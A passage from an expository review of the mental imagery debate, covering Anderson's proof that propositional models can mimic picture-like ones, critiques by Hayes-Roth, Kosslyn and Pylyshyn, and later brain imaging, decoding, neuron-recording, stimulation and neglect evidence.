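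Anderson also gave a general way to construct f. Start with a state in the original theory, find a stimulus that would produce it, and encode that stimulus by the rival's method:

```
f(I) = E*(E⁻¹(I))
```

This works if the rival keeps the necessary distinctions and if both encoding processes are primitive recursive, which roughly means that one can set a limit in advance on how much computation they will take. Anderson found it hard to imagine the brain computing anything that isn't primitive recursive. Under these conditions, a program could find the right stimulus by trying possible stimuli one after another. This would be a poor way to design a mind, but the proof only requires that the mapping can be computed.

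The method covers only states that some stimulus could produce. A representation of a half-rotated letter qualifies, because an experimenter could have shown the letter at that angle. For a state that arises only in thought, the theorist would have to supply a counterpart separately.

### Matching the response times

Because the mimic goes through corresponding states in the same order, it takes the same total time if each of its steps takes as long as the original's. However, one step of T* consists of three operations, while the original needs only one. Anderson solved this by assuming that the mimic performs its operations faster.

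For example, suppose the original takes 167 milliseconds to rotate a picture by 10°. If the rival takes 40 milliseconds to translate its state into a picture and 60 to translate it back, it can match the original's total time only by rotating the picture in 67 milliseconds. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule out the assumption of faster rotation, but thought nobody knew enough to do so. He also thought theorists would rarely need the assumption, because they could usually find a more direct version of T*, like the rule for doubling Roman numerals.

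### The letter R in two formats

Anderson illustrated the proof with Cooper and Shepard's task, in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or backward. His imagery model stores the letter as a matrix, or grid, with a 1 in each filled cell and a 0 in each empty one. E copies the display into the matrix. T rotates the matrix by a small angle, and the model repeats this until the letter is upright. D then compares the result with a stored matrix of the normal letter and answers "normal" if the filled cells match closely enough. The model must detect that the letter is upright before making this comparison, and Anderson assumed that some features of the letter make this detection possible.

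His propositional model describes an R as six segments that connect six points. The description includes propositions such as these:

```
STRAIGHT(S2, P1, P3)      S2 is a straight line from P1 to P3
LENGTH(S2, 20)            S2 is 20 units long
ANGLE(S1, S2, 90)         S1 and S2 meet at 90 degrees
AXIS(R, P3)               the letter turns around P3
VECTOR-ANGLE(P1, 90)      P1 lies in the 90-degree direction from P3
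```

P3 is the middle of the R's vertical stem, and the vector angles give the directions of the other five points from P3. When the letter turns, only these five numbers change. Suppose someone sees an R tilted 120° clockwise, and the model rotates it back in steps of 10°. The table gives the angles in degrees, measured counterclockwise from a line pointing right. The last column shows a backward R for comparison.

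| Point | At the start | After 6 steps | After 12 steps | Backward R, upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 330 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Top of the curve | 303 | 3 | 63 | 117 |
| Bottom of the curve | 240 | 300 | 0 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 150 | 210 | 270 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 195 | 255 | 315 | 225 |

T* adds 10 to each angle, going back to 0 at 360. D* compares the final angles with those stored for a normal R. If each step takes a sixth of a second, the letter turns at 60° per second. The matrix model also takes 12 steps of a sixth of a second to turn the letter 120°, so both models take 1 second for 60°, 2 seconds for 120° and 3 seconds for 180°.

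Under the formula for T*, the propositional model would draw the letter as a matrix, rotate the matrix and work out a new list of propositions at every step. Anderson pointed out that this would only change the angles in the list, which the model can do directly. The computation can therefore be simple even if its definition is complicated. He thought the propositional model was, if anything, more plausible than the imagery model he had derived it from, though he called this a subjective estimate.

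### What behavior can still rule out

Behavior can rule out a rival that fails the condition. Suppose the list for R gave the lengths of the segments and the angles between them, but not the vector angles. A normal R and a backward R would have identical lists, so no later process could give different answers for the two letters. People can tell them apart, so this theory must be false whatever processes it includes. A matrix with only four cells would fail for the same reason. Such tests show what information people retain, and a theory in either format can fail them by leaving out some of that information.

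Behavior can also rule out any particular pair of representation and process. Cooper and Shepard's results, for example, rule out a model that reaches the upright position in a single step, whether it uses a matrix or a list. As Anderson noted, disproving a model also disproves every model equivalent to it.

He thought the proof was a problem only for psychologists who wanted to find the one true theory. Psychologists could instead look for a model that fit the data, without having to show that no other model fit equally well. Even this was hard, because no explicit model of either kind came close to accounting for everything known about imagery.

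Processes are also difficult to identify. A theorist who proposes a different transformation process can often compensate by changing the assumptions about how people encode stimuli or produce responses. But theorists don't have quite as much freedom in choosing processes as in choosing representations, because a description of a process has to specify the form of its input and output.

### Whether real theories meet the condition

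Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. He listed five beliefs he considered fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function, such as f, connects the corresponding states of rival theories. He argued that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like theories of imagery seem to differ from their rivals in this way.

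Anderson assumed that such a one-to-one mapping exists between pictures and propositions, reasoning that a complete list of propositions can capture everything in a picture. But theories of imagery do not usually propose complete lists. A black-and-white grid of 5 by 5 cells can hold 2²⁵ patterns, or about 33.6 million. A theory in which people remember only which of three shapes they saw, and in which of four orientations, has 12 internal states. The grid's states cannot be mapped one-to-one onto those 12, and an experiment could easily show which theory is wrong.

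Hayes-Roth's objection is therefore good if it concerns the theories that psychologists have actually proposed. It is weaker as a defense of pictures, because a propositional theory can add the missing information without changing its format. For example, a list could contain a proposition for every filled cell in the grid, such as FILLED(3, 1) for the cell in column 3 and row 1. This list has as many possible states as the grid. Each entry can be true or false and follows a rule of formation, so it is hard to deny that the list is propositional by Anderson's definition. An imagery theorist might call the list a picture written out in words, but would then have to explain how a picture differs from such a list, apart from how people use it.

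Hayes-Roth also rejected the belief that behavior cannot distinguish between models. But Anderson had accepted that behavior can distinguish between many models, since they make different predictions. He had argued that behavior cannot reveal the format, because every successful model has equivalents in other formats.

A third supposed fallacy was that propositional models deserve as much credibility as imagery models because they can account for the same data. Anderson had already considered a similar objection, that a theory that predicted a result deserves more credit than one altered afterward to fit it. He answered that theorists often only feel that a representation implies a result, and that a rigorous prediction, if correct, supports the representation and process together. He added that every current theory must be wrong in many ways, so theorists should normally correct a theory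 when it fails and abandon it only when a much simpler alternative exists.

This answer is reasonable, but giving it means accepting much of the objection. If an imagery theory keeps predicting new results and its propositional rival keeps needing changes, we have good reason to prefer the imagery theory as a whole. It is still unclear how much of the theory's success is due to the format it proposes.

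Hayes-Roth last criticized two beliefs: that propositional descriptions are parsimonious models, and that imagery models cannot support research until someone makes them fully explicit. The first criticism applies better to Anderson's praise for the propositional model of R than to his proof, which he had said did not show which theory was simpler. The second has some merit, because Kosslyn's original comparison of images to a computer display was only a sketch, yet it led him to test whether people find details more slowly in small images and whether large images overflow. However, a sketch cannot show that a rival theory would not make the same predictions.

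### Whether the mimic contains the original

Kosslyn and colleagues called the formal proof "totally uninteresting". They thought Anderson had shown only that adding an operation and its inverse to any theory gives a less parsimonious theory with the same predictions. The formula for T* supports this complaint. If T rotates a picture, a propositional theory that uses f(T(f⁻¹(x))) also rotates a picture, and differs only in storing the result as propositions between steps. An imagery theorist could reasonably say that this rival includes mental pictures.

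Anderson replied that he had proved only that a mimic exists, and that simpler mimics might exist too. He agreed that if even the simplest mimic had to translate back and forth, that would be a good reason to reject it. But the proof does not guarantee a simpler mimic, so a theorist has to find one in each case. Kosslyn and colleagues pointed out that Anderson had worked out only one example, mental rotation, and they tried to show that the two models in it were not equivalent.

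They first objected, as they did to Hinton's theory, that people who compare descriptions should have no reason to rotate anything. Anderson's description of R partly avoids this objection, because it uses the same vector angles to represent the letter's orientation and to distinguish it from its mirror image. But the model could still answer immediately, without rotating anything, by subtracting the angle of the top of the stem from the angle of the top of the curve. At every tilt, the difference is 27° clockwise for a normal R and 27° counterclockwise for a backward one. To reproduce the human response times, Anderson has to assume that people cannot, or at least do not, take this shortcut.

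Kosslyn and colleagues also used image size to distinguish the two models. Their program handles cells one after another, so it has more to process when the image is larger. If the region containing the image grows from 10 by 10 cells to 20 by 20, it has 400 cells instead of 100, and each step takes four times as long. A rotation that took 2 seconds would then take 8. The list for R has five vector angles whatever the letter's size, so Anderson's direct version of T* would still take 2 seconds.

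Shwartz's finding that people rotate larger images more slowly therefore counted against this simple propositional model. The mimic that draws a matrix at every step could reproduce the finding, but Kosslyn and colleagues had dismissed that mimic. A theorist could also make the simple model change angles more slowly when a letter has longer segments, but there is no independent reason to expect this. The proof guarantees that some propositional model will fit the size effect, but that model may be more complicated than the one Anderson used to make his case.

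### Whether the faster operations are legitimate

Pylyshyn published a critique of Anderson in 1979, although he also opposed the picture theory. He restated his main objection in *Rules and Representations* (1988), a talk on Chomsky's influence. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they produce the same responses to the same stimuli. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those responses through the same operations on the same representations. Pylyshyn argued that weak equivalence is not enough because psychologists want to know how people arrive at their responses.

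Pylyshyn applied this to response times. Suppose two theories correctly predict how long people take to respond. One calculates the time from an equation, while in the other the time depends on how many operations a person performs. He thought almost any psychologist would prefer the second, because it explains why the responses take as long as they do. If Anderson's mimic matches the original only because the theorist adjusted the speed of each operation, its times are like those calculated from an equation.

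This is a strong argument against choosing the speeds case by case. It is weaker against the direct version of T*, in which response times also depend on the number of steps. It also doesn't fully answer the proof, because the intermediate states of Anderson's mimic correspond one-to-one with the original's. An experiment that interrupts people partway through, as Cooper's did, would therefore give the same result on both theories.

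Pylyshyn's talk also described evidence that can show whether the parts of a representation are real. Suppose one theory explains someone's behavior with 30 rules and another explains the same behavior with 40. If people can learn or lose one rule without the others changing, this helps to show which set of rules they have. Researchers could look for similar evidence in imagery. A person who loses an entire object from an image might have lost one proposition, while a person who loses an arbitrary patch might have lost part of an array.

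However, the mapping f also applies to damaged states. A list can lose exactly the propositions that describe a patch, and an array can lose exactly the cells that an object occupies. Evidence from damage can make one format a more natural explanation, but it cannot rule out the other.

Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In his original paper, he had agreed with people who felt that the distinction between two models becomes "almost meaningless" if their operations correspond exactly. Both critics found this hard to accept. He wrote that, at a useful level of abstraction, a system that uses pictures need not behave any differently from one that uses propositions. Calling the distinction almost meaningless is hard to reconcile with his statement that looking inside the brain could settle the question, because if the distinction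 were truly meaningless, there would be nothing to find there.

### Whether imagery is a special case

In any science, a different theory might fit the data equally well, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data. Pylyshyn and the linguist Noam Chomsky thought it was no more worrying in psychology than in physics. A physicist doesn't give up a well-supported hypothesis because someone might one day think of another, and in their view psychologists shouldn't either. They also distinguished between what a claim means and how to test it. If there is a fact about how people represent a letter, a claim about it can be true even if nobody yet knows how to check it.

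Anderson's argument goes further than the general point about underdetermination. It gives a method for constructing the alternative theory instead of only claiming that one could exist. It also applies to all the behavior that anyone could ever observe, so more behavioral experiments would not help. The proof shows that behavior alone is insufficient to identify the format, but it does not show that the format is unknowable, because researchers can also use other kinds of evidence.

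Anderson was reassured that physicists had made progress while using both wave and particle models of light. He thought psychologists could likewise use whichever of two equivalent models made a calculation easier. Pylyshyn offered a different comparison. Physicists can describe the motion of the planets with Newton's equations or with William Rowan Hamilton's later formulation, and they do not argue about which is correct, because nobody thinks the planets contain equations. But psychologists who say that people use propositions mean that people's minds contain something with that structure. Two theories can therefore differ about what the mind contains even if they predict the same behavior.

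This objection seems right about theories meant to describe representations in the mind. Anderson's more modest goal is still reasonable for someone who mainly wants to predict how people will perform.

Thomas (1989), in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation*, objected that Anderson's conclusion was less neutral than it appeared, because calling the dispute a nonissue treated imagery as one more data format in a computational mind. Anderson's framework does assume that people encode stimuli into internal states and then compute with those states. Kosslyn and Pylyshyn, whose differences Thomas considered rather trivial, both accepted that assumption, but psychologists such as Ulric Neisser rejected both mental pictures and the computational theory of mind. The proof compares representations within a computational theory, so it cannot show whether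 imagery requires such a theory.

### Evidence from the brain

Since behavior could not identify the format, Anderson considered other ways to do so. The most direct was to look inside the brain. If researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched a picture of an object, Anderson thought it would be possible but unreasonable to deny that the grid was a picture. In his view, people rightly trust direct observation unless they have a particular reason to doubt it.

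Anderson saw little chance of finding such a grid and thought that less direct evidence could not settle the question. Imagery theorists often cited differences between the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere appeared to be better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, as shown by patients with damage to one side and by people who responded faster to words or shapes on one side of their visual field. Anderson replied that the right hemisphere might store propositions about what things look like and the left propositions about words, or that both might use the same propositions but different procedures.

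A 1975 experiment by Karalyn Patterson and John Bradshaw supported the idea of different procedures. They asked people to compare faces with ones they had memorized. When the faces were easy to tell apart, people did better with faces in the left half of their visual field, which sends signals to the right hemisphere first. When the comparison was difficult, they did better with faces in the right half. They had learned the faces the same way for both tasks, so the difference probably came from how each hemisphere compared faces and not from where people had stored them. Brain imaging later gave researchers much more direct evidence, though they still disagree about whether it would satisfy Anderson.

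### Parsimony

Anderson thought parsimony might show whether people have one code or several. If people turn everything they see and hear into the same kind of proposition, the same laws should govern how they remember and use all of it. Researchers could test this by looking for different laws for visual and verbal information. A propositional theorist could explain away a single difference, for example by assuming that some mental procedures apply only to propositions about how things look. But Anderson admitted that a theory with many such exceptions would no longer be believable.

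The evidence Anderson had in 1978 was mixed. In his experiments with Paulson, interference was roughly as strong for faces as for verbal descriptions, which suggested a single code. But Edward Smith and Gerald Nielson had found that the number of features in a face affected how quickly people recognized it when they remembered it as a list of words, but not when they remembered it as a whole. Cooper had found something similar with polygons. If people can compare a whole shape at once but have to go through words one at a time, a theory with one code has to explain why.

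Anderson took this result seriously but had doubts about it, because no device he understood could compare ever more complicated objects without eventually slowing down or making mistakes. He suggested that people might have so many processors working at once that the shapes in these experiments never used them all. If so, the apparent difference between shapes and words might disappear if the shapes were complicated enough.

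### Efficiency

A system can often work faster if it has a suitable representation for each kind of information. Anderson's example was the programming language LISP, which at first stored everything as lists. A later version, INTERLISP, added arrays for information with a spatial layout and strings for sequences such as text. Programmers could have kept using lists for this information, but their programs would have run much more slowly.

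Anderson thought evolution would have favored separate codes for visual layouts, sequences of words and abstract relations, because people have to deal with all three. He found this argument "quite compelling", but acknowledged that parsimony supported a single propositional code.

Efficiency also makes some mimics less believable. Suppose people can compare all the parts of a shape at once but have to compare words one by one. A theorist could match these results with a single code by assuming that people compare shapes at full speed but deliberately slow down for words. Anderson called this assumption "outrageously inefficient". His proof relies on the same adjustment of speeds, so efficiency limits how freely a theorist can use the proof.

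However, these considerations depend on measuring how efficient a mind is. Anderson and Paul Kline had proposed using the efficiency of a computer simulation, but Anderson did not expect other psychologists to agree. A comparison that is slow on a computer that handles one item at a time might be quick in a brain that handles many at once.

### Why the number of codes does not reveal their character

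Suppose many experiments showed that people always process visual information faster than verbal information, and that no reasonable theory with one code could explain the difference. This would be good evidence for two codes, but it would not show that the visual code is an array.

Suppose, for example, that a theory says people store scenes in arrays and sentences in strings. A theorist can apply Anderson's proof to the visual code alone, replacing each array with a complete list of propositions and adding processes that change many of them at once. The new theory makes the same predictions about behavior and still has two codes with different rates of processing, but neither code is a picture.

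Parsimony does not necessarily favor the array here, because each theory has two codes and the new processes might be no more complicated than the old. Researchers also can't use efficiency to choose between the theories unless they already know which operations the brain performs easily. Neither format is faster in itself, as Anderson had argued about the map and the table of distances. Researchers might therefore use the two criteria to show that people use different codes for different information, but not to show how each code represents it.

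Anderson was not confident that psychologists would get even that far. People use many strategies, such as repeating things to themselves, which had already made it hard to tell whether short-term memory works differently for sights and sounds. The computer scientist Allen Newell had argued in 1973 that the mind was too complicated for researchers to understand by testing one simple contrast after another. Anderson feared that Newell was right, in which case progress would require models of many mental processes working together.

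### Anderson's later work

Anderson went on to build such models. His 1983 general theory of cognition, ACT*, gave the mind three kinds of representation: strings that preserve order, images that preserve spatial layout, and abstract propositions. These were the three codes the comparison with INTERLISP had suggested. He distinguished them by what people can do with each rather than by how a theorist writes them down, so the theory did not conflict with his proof.

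In 1987 Anderson distinguished the steps of a mental procedure from the way the mind carries them out, which determines their speed and reliability. He thought psychologists had a better chance of working out the steps. He responded to commentaries on this proposal in *Implementations, algorithms, and more* (Anderson, 1987).

By 1990 John Anderson had turned to an approach he called rational analysis, in which a researcher works out the best behavior given people's goals and environment. For example, people should find it easiest to remember the things they are most likely to need. Anderson adopted this approach partly because mental mechanisms are difficult to identify from behavior. A rational analysis can predict how memory will fade over time without specifying the format in which people store memories.

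## Brain imaging, brain stimulation and brain damage

In 1978, Anderson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a grid of brain activity that matched a picture of an object. But the areas that first process signals from the eyes contain something like a grid, which people use when they look at things. Once scanners could measure activity in these areas, researchers began to test whether people also use them to imagine things.

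Some of these studies show where activity occurs during imagery, some show what it encodes, and others show whether people need it to do a task. An area can be active during a task without helping people do it. *In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* (Kosslyn and Ochsner, 1994) describes the worry that the picture-like side of imagery plays no useful role, just as the heat from a light bulb doesn't help anyone read.

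### A map of the visual field

Early visual cortex, in the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, includes area 17 (also called V1 or primary visual cortex) and the neighboring area 18. As Dijkstra explains in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (2024), each neuron there responds only to signals from a very small part of the visual field. Neurons close together on the surface of the cortex respond to things close together in the world.

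The very back of area 17 responds to the center of the visual field, and places further forward respond to the outer parts. Each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the field. So when someone sees a letter F just to the left of center, the active neurons form a distorted F on the surface of the right hemisphere.

In monkeys, about half of the visual areas have a map of this kind. Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, groups all such areas as the visual buffer. This gave his theory the real surface that Pylyshyn had said it needed to explain scanning times. He compares the buffer to a pegboard because each location also carries codes for properties such as color and brightness.

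On Kosslyn's theory, the brain stores shapes in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, rather than on these maps. The stored code is compressed and does not depict the shapes. To form an image, a person activates this code so strongly that signals travel backward and produce a pattern on the maps. The anatomy makes this possible, since nearly every visual area that sends connections forward to another area also receives connections back from it. If the theory is right, early visual cortex should be active during imagery, the activity should follow the maps' layout, and disrupting it should make imagery worse.

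### Large and small images

The first tests used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. More active tissue receives more blood. In one experiment in *Visual Mental Imagery Activates Topographically Organized Visual Cortex* (1993), Kosslyn and his coworkers asked people whether an X would fall on a letter in a grid. Sometimes they saw the letter, and sometimes they had to imagine it. Part of area 17 was more active when they imagined the letter than when they saw it, which is surprising if imagery is just a weaker form of seeing.

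Another experiment in the same paper tested whether the activity's location on the map depends on the size of the image. Sixteen people closed their eyes and heard the name of a letter and a cue, such as "all straight", meaning they had to decide whether the capital letter had only straight lines. They pictured the letter either as small as they could while still making it out, or as large as they could while still picturing all of it. A small image should produce detailed activity in the part of the map for the center of the visual field, while a large one should produce activity that extends into the parts for the edges.

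The researchers subtracted the blood flow for one image size from that for the other. Small images produced more activity at a point 89 millimeters behind a landmark deep in the brain, and large images at a point 69 millimeters behind it. Kosslyn notes that these are about where one would expect the points to be, based on earlier scans of people looking at small and large patterns.

This result concerns where activity occurs, but because position on the map corresponds to position in the visual field, it is also indirect evidence that the activity encodes size. Critics suggested that the two sizes had activated two different areas instead of two parts of one map. The subtraction also compares the two conditions only with each other, so it doesn't show that either produced more activity than no imagery.

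### Why some scans found no activity

Other laboratories, including those of Per Roland and Bernard Mazoyer, scanned people during imagery and found nothing in area 17. Kosslyn and Ochsner noticed that they had used rest as the comparison. In one study, the researchers had even told people at rest to imagine blackness, which may itself be a kind of imagery. With made-up figures for blood flow, the problem looks like this:

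```
imagery 55, rest 55, listening 50

imagery − listening = 5
imagery − rest      = 0
```

Kosslyn and three coworkers tested this explanation in 1995. Before people knew what the experiment was about, the researchers scanned them while they listened to words and pressed a pedal. The researchers also scanned them at rest. Then people memorized line drawings and pictured them at the size of a square spanning 0.25, 4 or 16 degrees of the visual field. Imagery increased activity in area 17 compared with listening, but not compared with rest. The increase over listening shifted location with the size of the image, as the map predicts. Area 17 was more active at rest than during listening, so the choice of baseline could explain the conflict.

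The choice of baseline could not explain every failure to find activity in area 17, however. In 1996, Emmanuel Mellet and colleagues used a listening baseline and still found none when participants followed spoken directions to build an imagined figure out of blocks. Kosslyn suggests that this task required only a rough sense of direction, which people might represent in the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the brain. In 2003, he and William Thompson reviewed more than 50 imaging studies. Researchers were more likely to find activity in areas 17 and 18 if the task required fine details of shape and if they used sensitive scanners, and less likely if the task was spatial.

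Dijkstra argues that researchers should not simply ask whether early visual cortex is "active" during imagery. Its neurons are so sensitive to detail that their pattern of activity changes whenever an object or the eyes move. Someone asked to imagine a tree several times may picture its branches in a different place each time, so the patterns can cancel out when researchers average the scans.

Dijkstra also suggests that imagery works partly by quieting neurons that represent other things, which fits the rivalry results of Pace et al. Suppose that four groups of neurons cover four places from left to right, and that each has an activity of 5 when a person imagines nothing. Imagining something on the left then reduces the activity of the two groups on the right, and the reverse:

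```
                          four places        total
nothing                 5    5    5    5      20
something on the left   5    5    2    2      14
something on the right  2    2    5    5      14
average of left, right  3.5  3.5  3.5  3.5    14
```

Total activity falls during imagery, so a researcher looking for increased activity would find none. The second and third rows still clearly show what the person is imagining, but their average does not.

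Dijkstra adds that many mental images contain little detail. In one study, people imagined someone knocking a ball off a table, and most of them said afterwards that they had not imagined basic details such as the ball's color. If early visual cortex represents fine detail, it may contribute little when people imagine a scene so sketchily.

This last explanation is plausible, but it could account for almost any failure to find activity unless researchers measure the detail in some other way. Several studies have partly done this by asking people how vivid their images are. The more vivid people said their images were, the more closely the patterns in early visual cortex resembled those during perception.

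### Reading the content of an image

Researchers use decoding to find out what the activity encodes. They train a computer program on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which detect changes in blood oxygen, to recognize from the pattern of activity which of several things a person is looking at. They then test the program on scans of the same person imagining those things. If its accuracy is better than chance, the patterns for seeing and imagining must have something in common. Dijkstra cites successful tests of this kind in early visual cortex with striped patterns, letters, shapes and objects.

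A successful guess does not show what the patterns have in common. A program might tell an imagined face from an imagined house without using anything about their lines or positions. Naselaris and colleagues (2015), in *A voxel-wise encoding model for early visual areas decodes mental images*, therefore started with a model of simple visual features. They showed people photographs and worked out how strongly each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, responded to particular locations, orientations and levels of detail. In simplified form, the model for a voxel is a weighted sum:

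```
predicted activity = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + ...
```

For example, a voxel might have a large weight for vertical edges at the upper left. The model can then predict the activity that any picture should produce, even one the person has never seen.

The same people memorized works of art and imagined them in the scanner. The researchers compared their brain activity with the model's predictions for the artwork and for thousands of randomly chosen pictures, and accurately identified the imagined artwork. They did better when they used voxels more strongly tuned to simple visual features. According to the 2015 review *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications*, the model could distinguish an imagined artwork from other works by the same artist. It performed worse than when people looked at the pictures, but much better than chance.

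This is strong evidence that activity in early visual cortex during imagery encodes where edges are and which way they run. The name of a painting, or a general idea of its subject, would not be enough to produce these results. In *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex*, Senden and colleagues (2019) used the map to reconstruct the shapes of letters that people imagined. But decoding shows only that the information is present, not that people use it. Researchers have also decoded imagined content from early visual cortex in people with aphantasia, who report no voluntary visual imagery.

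Information about mental images may be clearer in the parietal lobe than in early visual cortex. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which part of the parietal lobe represented the orientation of imagined patterns more strongly than area 17 did. Borst and Kosslyn had already suggested that a parietal region holds the spatial layout people scan in a mental image.

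### The left fusiform gyrus

Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues (2021), in *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus*, combined the results of many fMRI studies to see which areas were consistently active. Their main analysis covered 27 experiments with 380 people and compared visual imagery with rest or another control task. They took the published coordinates of each experiment's peaks of activity and tested whether peaks from different experiments fell close together more often than they would by chance.

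The peaks clustered in frontal and parietal areas involved in attention and working memory, and in a small region of the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. Spagna and colleagues named this region the fusiform imagery node. They found no cluster in early visual cortex. Because the lack of a cluster is only weak evidence that an area is inactive, they also calculated the ratio of evidence for activity to evidence for no specific activity at each point in the brain. In early visual cortex, this ratio was below 0.33, their threshold for concluding that imagery did not consistently activate an area.

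They worried that some control tasks might have involved imagery, so they repeated the first analysis with only the ten experiments that used rest as a comparison. They again found no activity in early visual cortex, and with so few experiments, the fusiform region did not appear either. This check adds little, because people may also form images at rest, as Kosslyn's 1995 experiment suggested.

The meta-analysis looked for where activity increases and did not test what that activity encodes. Spagna and colleagues left out decoding studies unless they also reported ordinary increases in activity, and most of the experiments they included used complex things such as faces, words and objects. A pattern in early visual cortex that changes from image to image without raising overall activity would therefore not show up. The results are good evidence that visual imagery does not always increase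 activity in early visual cortex, but they do not conflict with the decoding results.

Later work supports a role for the fusiform gyrus, though the evidence for the left side in particular is less clear. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* also reports a separate 2026 meta-analysis by Hawes and colleagues, which linked imagery of objects to the left fusiform gyrus and nearby areas. Spatial imagery instead activated a pathway through the parietal lobes on both sides, which fits Kosslyn's explanation of why the block-building task did not activate area 17. *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* (2025) found no significant difference between the left and right sides of this part of the temporal lobe. However, it compared imagining people with imagining places, whereas the left-sided effect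 usually appears when researchers compare imagery with rest or another task.

*The Fusiform Imagery Node* (2026) draws on 7-tesla fMRI scans, which use a stronger magnet than most and can separate smaller regions. The fusiform region was active whether people imagined objects, colors, words, faces or spatial relationships, while neighboring regions were more selective. The fusiform region might therefore help to produce mental images of any kind, but its activity does not show what format it uses.

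### Recordings from single neurons

A voxel contains many neurons, so two tasks can activate the same voxel while using different neurons. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (2026), Fleming and Dijkstra point out that the overlap seen in scans could therefore come from separate, adjacent circuits. Closer examination has already shown that some regions earlier studies took to be shared are separate. *A network linking scene perception and spatial memory systems* (2021) found that seeing places and recalling them activated neighboring regions with very little overlap.

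Researchers need to record from neurons directly to check whether the same ones take part in perceiving and imagining objects. Wadia and colleagues (2026), in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, did this in patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the ventral temporal cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe, which people use to recognize objects.

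The researchers first worked out how the neurons encode objects that people see. They ran pictures through an artificial neural network trained to recognize objects, and used its internal activity to give each object a position in a 50-dimensional space. Most of the visually responsive neurons had a preferred direction, or axis, in this space. The further an object lay along a neuron's axis, the more strongly the neuron responded.

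A version with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose an object has the coordinates (2, 1), and two neurons have the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To find how far the object lies along an axis, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

```
neuron A:   0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
neuron B:   0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1
```

No other position gives 2 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B, so anyone who knows the axes can work out the object's coordinates from the responses. With many neurons, the researchers could reconstruct what a patient was looking at.

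Wadia and colleagues recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients, and 367 of these neurons had a clear axis. Six of the patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. In this part of the experiment, 43 of the 107 neurons with a clear axis (about 40 percent) became active again. Their responses followed the same axes as during viewing, and the researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from these responses. Fleming and Dijkstra add that a code based on how the objects looked explained the activity better than one based on what they meant.

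In *Imagine That* (2026), an article from Caltech, Wadia says that imagining something returns the visual system to the state it was in when the person first saw it. This goes too far, because only 40 percent of the neurons became active again, and the researchers could easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing an object or imagining it. However, Fleming and Dijkstra think the 40 percent figure is probably an underestimate, partly because the recordings are noisy.

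The recordings are the best evidence that imagery reuses the code of perception in individual neurons, but the code is not like a picture. No neuron represents a part of the object, and distances between neurons do not represent distances on it. This fits Kosslyn's theory, in which the temporal lobes store shapes without depicting them. But the experiment does not show that people then form a picture in early visual cortex, or that they need these neurons to imagine things.

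### Disrupting early visual cortex

Moscovitch, Behrmann and Winocur (1994), in a commentary published alongside Kosslyn and Ochsner's, argued that scans of healthy people can never show whether a brain area is necessary for imagery. To find that out, researchers have to see what happens when the area stops working normally.

Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, temporarily disrupted area 17 with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. People then compared sets of stripes, for example by length, either from memory with their eyes closed or while looking at them. PET scans had shown that area 17 is active when people do this task from memory. People did worse on both versions after stimulation of the back of the brain than after a sham treatment, and Kosslyn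 says the two deficits were about the same size.

Another group found a similar effect. In *Involvement of primary visual cortex in visual mental imagery* (1999), pulses to the back of the head slowed people down in a letter-imagery task if they came after a delay of at least 300 milliseconds. A late effect would make sense if signals must first travel back to early visual cortex from areas that store the letter's shape.

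Unlike the scans, these experiments test whether performance depends on normal activity in the stimulated tissue, but it is less clear which tissue that is. Spagna and colleagues object that a pulse can also affect neurons that connect early visual cortex to the rest of the visual system, so performance may suffer because of effects further along. They also describe a 2020 study in which Rebecca Keogh and colleagues used a weak electric current to make visual cortex less excitable, which made people's mental images stronger. Less activity might reduce background noise that competes with the image, which would fit Dijkstra's suggestion that imagery works by quieting irrelevant neurons. If so, the effect of stimulation does not simply show that more activity in early visual cortex produces better images.

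Direct electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce images. Liu et al., in *Hemispheric asymmetries in visual mental imagery*, report that this happens mostly when the right temporal lobe is stimulated. This suggests that activity starting there can be enough to produce an image, although the activity may spread to other areas, including early visual cortex.

Kosslyn also cites evidence that activity in area 17 correlates with performance across individuals. Among the 16 people in his experiment with large and small letters, those with less blood flow in area 17 took longer to answer (r = −0.65). The correlation remained after he and his coworkers took account of two other brain regions. But people who were more alert, for example, might have had both more activity and faster responses, so the correlation does not show that performance depends on area 17, whereas stimulation can.

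### Patients who ignore one side of an image

After damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, some people ignore things on the opposite side of space, a condition called neglect. In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two such patients in Milan to describe the city's cathedral square from memory. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral from the far end of the square, they mentioned buildings on the right and omitted most of those on the left. When they then imagined standing at the cathedral doors and looking the other way, they described buildings they had omitted before and left out ones they had named.

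The patients still knew about both sides of the square, but what they could report depended on where they imagined themselves standing, so they must have used a representation organized around that viewpoint. It could have been a picture or a description that gives positions relative to the viewer, like the ones Hinton proposed a year later, since both have a left and a right side.

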